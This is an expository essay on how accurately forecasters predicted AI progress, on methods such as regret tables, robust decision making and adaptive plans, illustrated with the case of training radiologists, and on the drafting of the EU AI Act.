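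The table shows the average probability each of the two groups gave to results that AI later achieved. The figures come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* by the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
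| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the group that gave the event a 9.7% chance gets a Brier score of 0.82, and the group that gave it 24.6% gets 0.57, because the event happened. Lower scores are better, so both groups would have done better by answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

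Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about a recent result. Steinhardt reports that in the first round, around the time Google's system scored 50.3% on MATH, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score would be above 55% in 2024. The specialists may have done better simply because they had heard about Google's result. Later in the tournament, the superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably.

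Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant could not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

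### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best forecasts came from an online survey about the year 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through a newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes them as fairly junior. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

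| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

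These forecasts were good, and two were almost exact, but they covered only about a year. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced a new reasoning model, o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%. Many respondents answered after that, so they had much less progress left to predict.

The group was less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Survey respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time.

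The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the total a year earlier. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given $19.2 billion, so most of the error would have remained.

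Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The same group was right about AI's test scores but did not predict how much people would pay for it or worry about it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The experts answer a new set of questions every month, as do about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

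In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

A forecast about difficult programming problems failed even sooner. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. As one reader pointed out, the set of questions was very small, and GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15. The previous best models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the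 improvement was real but less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's measure of task length, this time for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed. Most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had therefore appeared within three weeks of the survey's opening.

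Among the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose, and the superforecasters' estimates rose about twice as much as the experts'. The superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time is now 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

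### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the main case of forecasters expecting too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

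The scenario had AI improving at software engineering faster than it did. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion several months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the results depend on the methods they chose. They combined the predictions by category to get 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%, although they consider this method a worse guide. Progress in METR's task lengths ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

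This error is small compared with those in the other contests. *AI 2027* predicted most things several months too early, whereas the expert panel's median forecast for FrontierMath was about four years too late.

### Why most forecasts were too low

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were too cautious about AI in particular. They had earned their reputation mainly by forecasting world affairs, where expecting little change usually works, as it did on many of the tournament's questions. But that habit can't fully explain their caution about AI, because they also expected far more progress on climate technology than there was.

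Old base rates are another likely cause. A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, and superforecasters usually start from one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. He reasoned that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average, and people had solved one. He then raised his estimate because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland settled on 40% by 2030, about twice the median for both experts and superforecasters.

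Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 cannot count before late 2028. Mayland's forecast will probably earn an excellent score, but anyone who took it to mean that AI would not solve such a problem by 2027 would have been wrong.

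Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest might have done better with a different base rate. One commenter suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On one language benchmark, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who started from that kind of evidence would have been less confident that MATH scores would stay below 20%.

Forecasters also failed to extend trends that were already visible. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and specialists expected 6% to 20%, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Over ten years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by less than 3, while growth of 34% multiplies it by almost 19. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending in 2024 was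 $35 million, well below Epoch's estimate of $60 million for 2023.

The same failure appears on a smaller scale in the AI Digest survey. Epoch read respondents' explanations for their Cybench forecasts and found that many had not extended the existing trend. Some only said that the benchmark seemed hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills.

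Forecasters can extrapolate only if they know which trend to extend. Todd says his forecasts in early 2025 were too low mainly because AI had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. In 2021 there was no useful trend on MATH, because researchers had tried few models and all of them had scored very low. Extrapolation would have improved the forecasts of spending and revenue, but it would not have predicted the jump to 50.3% on MATH.

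### Could it have been bad luck?

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. His latest example is from the summer of 2026, when leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. He also reports that some experts don't think there is an anomaly to explain.

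These experts have a reasonable case. Something with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so no single surprise shows that a forecaster was biased. A run of surprises is stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. If a forecaster has an even chance of being too low on each of ten questions, the chance of being too low on all ten is about 1 in 1,000 if the questions are unrelated, but 1 in 4 if they depend on only two underlying events. The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are closely related, since better language models explain all of them and two concern mathematics.

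The best evidence in the forecasters' favour comes from a larger set of questions, in a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned on Metaculus in 2019. The questions came due between six months and more than six years later. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias towards guessing too high or too low. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

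Prieto doubts that some of those other questions are very informative about AI. The computing questions, for instance, included some about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Without the doubtful questions, results on the remaining benchmark questions tend in the same direction as those in the other contests. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

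Prieto found no sign that forecasts for about two years ahead were less accurate than forecasts for under one year. Both were only narrowly better than chance, and much worse than forecasts on Metaculus generally. The range he could test was too short to contradict the finding that errors grow over ten years, but his results suggest that choosing a horizon of one year instead of two improves accuracy little.

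Forecasts of AI benchmarks made in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026 were mostly too low, and different people made them on different platforms, so by the end of 2026 luck has become harder to accept as an explanation. But nearly all of these forecasts cover a single period in which AI improved unusually fast. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in that period, but much weaker evidence that today's forecasts, which many people have already raised, will also be too low. *AI 2027* and the respondents who overshot on SWE-Bench Verified show that forecasters can correct too far.

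### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and ranked the groups that made them by accuracy. He puts superforecasters and the public last, because they underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever the company heads promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

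That rule is loose, since the top of its range is three times the bottom. For something promised for ten years from now, it gives a date between 2036 and 2056.

The choice of period also favours the company leaders. People who always predict fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast, even if they have no special knowledge. Hassabis's suggestion about a Millennium Prize problem was off by only a few months, although OpenAI achieved the result rather than his own company. But in 2023, outside the 18 months Todd considered, Suleyman wrongly predicted that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. Leaders also make many public remarks, most of them too vague to score, and the ones that came true are easy to remember.

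Experts and superforecasters differ less than the ranking suggests. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. Superforecasters now give an earlier date than experts for eight-hour tasks. They also gave the earliest date for AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. All three dates look late, because AI models had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

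Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling superforecasters bullish on this point. Many of them expected an early AI win because they thought the test's many questions about weather, sport and share prices favoured machines. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is a fair warning that forecasters can predict the same date for very different reasons.

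Todd has a stake in his review's finding that almost everyone was too cautious. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype, so the finding vindicates him. He also chose the examples and graded himself. But he is open about his mistakes. On the expert panel he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

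Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. His broad finding that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and revenue matches the results of contests that other people ran and scored, but his ranking of the forecasters is less certain.

### Whom to trust about 2036

The 2022 tournament was partly a test of whether the people who did best over one to three years could be relied on for ten-year forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

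The people who were most accurate on the 38 questions disagree about 2100 roughly as much as everyone else does, so picking them out would not settle the disagreement. Short-range skill may still be useful for longer forecasts, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. The 38 questions may also sort people poorly, because many concerned subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

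The AI Digest survey, which was entirely about AI, had a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch explains how people can agree about next year and disagree about the next decade. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ partly on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards general abilities. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. If both predict the same benchmark scores, we can't use those scores to decide which of them to believe.

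Nardo argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions, often by taking a steady trend seriously even when it implied something strange. In Nardo's view, the future of AI now depends more on politics, the economy and culture, where the same forecasters have done worse and there is often no trend to extend. Their success on technical questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will predict AI's future. The results for the revenue and public opinion questions in the AI Digest survey fit this argument.

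Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about current events, but that they too have underestimated AI progress.

Short-range results are still useful for ruling out unreliable forecasters. A forecaster who repeatedly gives very low probabilities to things that then happen is overconfident, and will probably be overconfident about 2036 too. The results also support using many forecasters instead of one, since the group median was much more accurate than the typical individual. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, to help decide how much weight to give each group's longer-range forecasts.

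The next set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The 2030 answers will be the first direct evidence of whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

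## Choosing a plan when no probability can be trusted

Hospitals that train doctors can't wait until 2030 to find out which forecasters to trust. In the United States, training a radiologist, a doctor who interprets X-rays and other scans, often takes five or six years after medical school (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). A hospital that sets its intake in 2026 therefore helps decide how many radiologists there will be in the 2030s, even if it trusts no forecast.

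### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

On 24 November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. In the fuller quotation printed by The New Republic, he allowed for some delay: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Those ten years ended in November 2026.

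Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage challenged it. He now separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was well qualified to predict that AI would take over the reading of scans. But whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, who may sign a report and how many scans patients will need, and Hinton had no special knowledge of these matters.

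### Radiology ten years later

The prediction was partly right. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds the performance of human physicians. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, is more guarded because most radiology programs look for a single condition in one type of image, so a doctor would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Both accounts can be true, since a program can be better than doctors at finding lung nodules but useless on a scan for another condition.

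But following the advice would have been a serious mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years and that there is still a shortage. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Gans reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

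Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and private insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI, which was supposed to reduce their work, had made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

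In 2025 Hinton conceded he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

A bad result alone does not prove that a decision was unreasonable. It is harder to say what a hospital should have done in 2016, when it could not know whether the forecast was right.

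### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. A fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but it knows from its records roughly how many in a thousand will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. In 2016, for example, there were no records of how often a medical specialty disappears within ten years of a breakthrough in neural networks.

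Knight did not think this distinction always affects what people should do. He wrote that someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds and treats it like any other probability. The insurer's advantage comes from pooling thousands of houses, which makes its losses predictable. A country that closes its radiology programmes cannot pool its risk this way, because it is making one very large bet.

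Three RAND researchers, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), define deep uncertainty more broadly in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They use the term when analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces produce outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, and how good or bad each one would be.

Radiology in 2016 involved all of them. Nobody knew whether cheaper readings would mean fewer radiologists or more scans. Hinton and most radiologists disagreed about the odds. People with the same forecast could still disagree about whether it is worse for a patient to wait months for a diagnosis or for a doctor to train for years for a job that no longer exists.

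### Three plans and three futures

Suppose a hospital system in 2016 considers three plans: stop training radiologists, keep the intake as it is, or halve the intake and review it every year. It also considers three futures, in which AI replaces radiologists, assists them or stalls. The table shows an invented cost for each combination, with the plan's regret in brackets. Regret is the plan's cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan for the same future.

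| Plan | AI replaces | AI assists | AI stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | 0 (0) | 80 (75) | 100 (100) | 100 |
| Keep the intake | 40 (40) | 5 (0) | 0 (0) | 40 |
| Halve it, with yearly review | 15 (15) | 25 (20) | 30 (30) | 30 |

If AI stalls, for example, the best choice is to keep the intake, which has a loss of 0. Stopping training has a loss of 100, mostly because patients would have too few doctors, so its regret is also 100.

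One common rule, which Lempert and colleagues trace to the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that means halving the intake, although halving isn't the cheapest plan in any of the three futures. The hospital accepts a moderate loss in every future to avoid a very large one, and it needs no probabilities to decide this.

Other reasonable rules lead to a different choice. If the hospital treats the three futures as equally likely, the average cost is 60 for stopping, 23 for halving and 15 for keeping the intake, so keeping it is best. Under Savage's rule, a single extreme future can also determine the result, however unlikely it is, and people in a group can manipulate the outcome by misstating how seriously they take each future.

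Lempert and colleagues therefore use a looser test. They call a plan robust if its regret is small across a wide range of plausible futures when measured by the different values of the people involved. A plan can pass this test even if another plan has a smaller worst-case regret.

### From scenario planning to robust decision making

The three futures in the table are scenarios. In scenario planning, planners write several different accounts of the future, usually without probabilities, and look for a plan that does reasonably well in all of them. This helps people who disagree to work together. Someone convinced that AI will stall can find that future among the scenarios, but also has to consider what happens if it doesn't stall.

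Scenario planning is only as good as the few stories the planners choose. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly expected businesses to communicate mostly by electric transmission, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work. As Lempert and colleagues point out, nobody in 1893 could have known which commentators to believe, but a varied collection of forecasts may contain something close to what happens.

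Robust decision making, the method they propose, uses computers to test plans against far more futures than people could write by hand. It begins with a discussion in which the people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the results they care about, and how actions and uncertainties might combine to produce those results. For radiology, the uncertainties would include how accurate AI becomes, when insurers accept its readings, how fast demand for scans grows, and how many doctors retire.

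A computer then generates hundreds to millions of futures by combining different assumptions. Five uncertainties with ten possible values each produce 100,000 combinations. The analysts calculate the regret of every plan in every future. They do not need to believe that any particular future will occur, so they can use a model that would be far too crude for forecasting.

Next, the analysts search for futures in which the leading plan fails badly. They might find that halving the intake does well unless demand for scans rises quickly and hospitals can't expand their programmes again in time. The hospital can then change the plan, for example by keeping enough teaching staff to restore the full intake, and the analysts repeat the search.

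No plan is likely to work in every future, so the hospital should finish with a plan it can defend and a description of the conditions in which that plan would fail. It can then decide whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, which is easier than predicting what the world will look like in ten years.

Lempert and colleagues tried their method on economic development and the environment in the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed plan was robust. To do well in very different futures, a plan had to change as people learned more.

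### Plans that change

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now and what would justify doing something else. Lempert and colleagues describe a version, developed by James Dewar and others, that has three parts. The first is actions meant to make a good future more likely. The second is hedges, which are actions that limit the damage if a bad future arrives. The third is signposts, which are observations that would show the plan needs to change.

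A hospital system that halved its intake of trainees in 2016 could have hedged by teaching them skills that AI was unlikely to take over soon, such as performing procedures guided by scans. Its signposts could have included the number of unfilled jobs, the growth in scans and any decision by Medicare to pay for a scan reading that no doctor had checked. The hospital system would also have had to decide in advance what change in each signpost would lead it to raise or lower the intake.

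In the table, the third plan is best only because the hospital acts on the yearly reviews. Suppose it halves its intake but never acts on them, and that this costs half as much as stopping intake when AI assists or stalls. The costs are then 40 and 50 instead of 25 and 30. The plan's largest regret rises to 50, so keeping the intake becomes the better plan.

Unfilled jobs would be a poor signpost on their own, because radiologists take so long to train. If American programmes halved their 1,208 places, the first smaller class would not finish for at least five years. By the time employers noticed the shortage, at least five smaller classes would have started, and the country would end up with about 3,000 fewer radiologists than it would otherwise have had. A change in Medicare's rules or a rise in the number of scans would give an earlier warning.

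*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, a paper about adapting to climate change, says this problem is generally unsolved. Planners have worked on choosing signposts, but it remains unclear how to design monitoring that detects a change early enough to act on it.

Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or leave it to their successors. A hospital that promises to "keep the situation under review" without naming a signpost does not have an adaptive plan.

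### What a rough probability can settle

Many statisticians and philosophers would object that the hospital cannot avoid probabilities. Bayesians hold that a rational person has some degree of belief in every possible outcome, revises it as evidence arrives, and acts on it. On this view, a hospital that stops training radiologists has judged AI likely enough to replace them, even if it never states a probability.

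The radiology costs show how far this argument goes. Leave out the future in which AI stalls, and let *p* be the chance that AI replaces radiologists. The expected costs are

stop training: 80(1 − *p*)

keep the intake: 40*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

halve it, with yearly review: 15*p* + 25(1 − *p*)

Keeping the intake is cheapest if *p* is below about 44%, halving it is cheapest between about 44% and 79%, and stopping it is cheapest above about 79%. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 35%, because it should keep the intake in either case. Bringing back the third future changes little, since keeping the intake is still cheapest whenever the chance of replacement is below 44%, and stopping is always cheapest above about 82%.

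A forecast too rough to trust as a number can still be good enough to settle a choice. Lempert and colleagues recommend checking how far the assumed probabilities would have to move before the decision changed. They think probabilities are most useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties are left.

Ignoring a believable rough forecast can be expensive. If the chance of replacement is 20%, keeping the intake costs 12 on average and halving it costs 23. A hospital that halved its intake anyway, because that plan had the smallest worst-case regret, would pay almost twice as much on average to protect against a replacement that probably would not happen.

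This calculation also shows where Hinton's advice went wrong. Suppose a hospital in 2016 had been 95% sure that AI would read scans better than doctors within ten years. It might still have given only even odds that insurers and regulators would then let AI work without a doctor, and even odds that other staff could take over the rest of the radiologist's job. The chance of replacement would be 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24%, well below 44%, so the hospital could have accepted nearly all of Hinton's prediction and still rejected his advice.

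Someone could have worked this out at the time. *Prediction Machines*, a book by Gans and his co-authors, examined what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term. These included choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when a doctor had information it lacked. The book did not claim that radiologists would necessarily fill these roles.

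### Futures that nobody listed

The 44% threshold depends on the invented costs, and the regrets also depend on which futures the hospital considers. Suppose it adds a fourth, in which AI makes scans so cheap that demand for radiologists rises. This is closer to what happened than any of the original three. In this future, stopping the intake might cost 150, halving it 60 and keeping it 10. The largest regret for halving the intake rises to 50, while the largest for keeping it remains 40, so the hospital should now keep it.

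Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also reverse the decision. With the original three futures, suppose someone proposes doubling the intake, at a cost of 90 if AI replaces radiologists, 15 if it assists them and −15 (a gain) if it stalls. The largest regret of this plan is 90, so it loses. But it is the best plan if AI stalls, and this raises the regret of each other plan in that future by 15. The largest regret for halving the intake rises from 30 to 45, so keeping the intake unchanged wins with 40.

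Lempert and colleagues accept that their method is most vulnerable when the list of futures is too narrow. They advise analysts to include futures that may be impossible rather than risk leaving out an important one, and to examine a strange future closely only if it affects the choice of plan. This is sensible, but it brings back judgements of probability, because somebody has to decide whether the strange future is plausible enough to count.

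A longer list of futures does not help with something nobody has imagined. A court planning for AI in 2016 could have considered futures in which AI replaced lawyers, assisted them or stalled, and varied the dates and costs in a million ways. None of those futures would have included a program that invents court decisions unless somebody had thought of it. Knight allowed for such cases by setting apart events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

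Bayesians have the same problem. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that Bayesian reasoning works only if the truth is among the possibilities a person is considering, and that many people who thought hard about AI did not consider the rise of language models. The essay warns against concluding that scenario planning must be better. Scenario planners may assume even more firmly that they know roughly how events will unfold, and while forecasters at least get a bad score when they do poorly, scenario planners may have no way to notice that none of their scenarios is any good.

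A plan can work in a future nobody foresaw if that future creates the same need as one the planners considered. If a court had required lawyers to read every case they cite because it feared careless human research, the rule would also have protected it against invented cases. A hospital that has a doctor check each AI reading for missed tumours will probably also catch some tumours that the program has invented. Such measures guard against a type of harm, whatever causes it, so planners can adopt them without predicting the cause. However, some surprises cause a kind of harm that nobody was guarding against.

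### RAND's advice on planning for AI

More than twenty years after Lempert's book, Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, applied similar ideas to artificial general intelligence. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They also want forecasters to answer questions about decisions. An official learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless a forecaster can also estimate how a particular policy would change that chance.

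They rate each signal that planners might watch on its consistency and independence. Trends in computing power and investment get high ratings, as does the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws gets a medium rating. Specific dates and forecasts of economic effects get low ratings.

A reliable signal can still be the wrong one for a particular decision. Computing power and investment in AI grew enormously after 2016, and a hospital that watched only these would have become increasingly confident in Hinton's advice while its radiology department ran short of staff. Sarma and colleagues partly recognise this by matching different policies to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, since a dangerous ability matters before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts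 say. Policies on jobs can wait for visible effects on employment, but governments need to build the means to respond, such as retraining schemes, years in advance.

Their report recommends "clear reassessment triggers", such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research, but it cautions against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and gained users extremely fast, but no single achievement of this kind led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

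These two recommendations are compatible if crossing a threshold leads to a review rather than a fixed response. The software trigger may be close. When Sarma and colleagues were writing, METR's estimate for a leading model was nearly five hours of human work, but Faisal later put the best agents at about a working week. If a government waits until AI reaches the trigger to decide who will conduct the review, it will lose time it may need.

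A common argument for acting early is that preparing too little for powerful AI would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but warn that it can justify almost any amount of spending, since a planner can always point to a possible catastrophe. Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Strict rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the useful inventions that people never pursued.

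In radiology, a shortage developed, so even the cautious plan of halving the intake would probably have harmed patients. The prediction may also have done some damage without any hospital acting on it. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing her profession could discourage medical students and make the shortage worse.

Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as training officials who understand the technology and building the capacity to test new systems. They admit that these measures may not be enough. If artificial general intelligence arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, many of the measures would not be ready in time.

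### The misuse of "we don't know"

People who plan without a trusted forecast may find it easier to believe what they like. Alexander considered replacing his article on AI forecasts with the words "WE DON'T KNOW", but decided against it partly because readers would use them as "an excuse to cheat". Some would reason that since AI isn't definitely coming soon, it must be far off, and others that since it isn't definitely far off, it must be coming soon.

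He expects people to do the same with forecasts they know to be poor. Someone who wants a later date will say that experts fall for hype, and someone who wants an earlier one will say that new technology always catches experts off guard. Both use the uncertainty to move the date the way they want, even though the forecast could be wrong in either direction. Alexander thinks that bad forecasts are still better than these adjustments, because many forecasters have already tried to allow for their own biases.

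The thresholds in the radiology example make this kind of cheating easier to spot. A hospital director who says nobody can predict AI, and therefore keeps the intake unchanged to save money, is acting as if the chance of replacement were below 44%. One who says the same thing and closes the programme is acting as if it were above 79%. Colleagues can ask either director to justify that assumption, even if they have no better estimate themselves.

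## Rules written before chatbots, and rules written to be revised

Lawmakers face the hospital's problem on a larger scale. A law takes years to write and then applies for many more, so its drafters have to guess what they will be regulating. The European Union guessed wrong with its AI Act, which it began writing before ChatGPT was released and finished afterwards.

### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note, describes how the proposal divided AI systems by risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses with "unacceptable" risk. It would let companies sell high-risk systems if they tested and documented them and made sure people could oversee them. For systems with limited risk, the main requirement was to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

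A system's category depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier described in instructions and advertising. An annex covering eight areas listed high-risk purposes, including marking exams, sorting job applications and helping judges research the law.

A general chatbot has no single intended purpose. Under the proposal, a company that sold judges a legal research program would have had to show that the program was accurate, but a company whose chatbot answered the same legal questions for a lawyer would only have had to tell the lawyer that the chatbot was a machine. The Commission used chatbots as its example of limited risk, and the danger it had in mind was that people would mistake them for humans.

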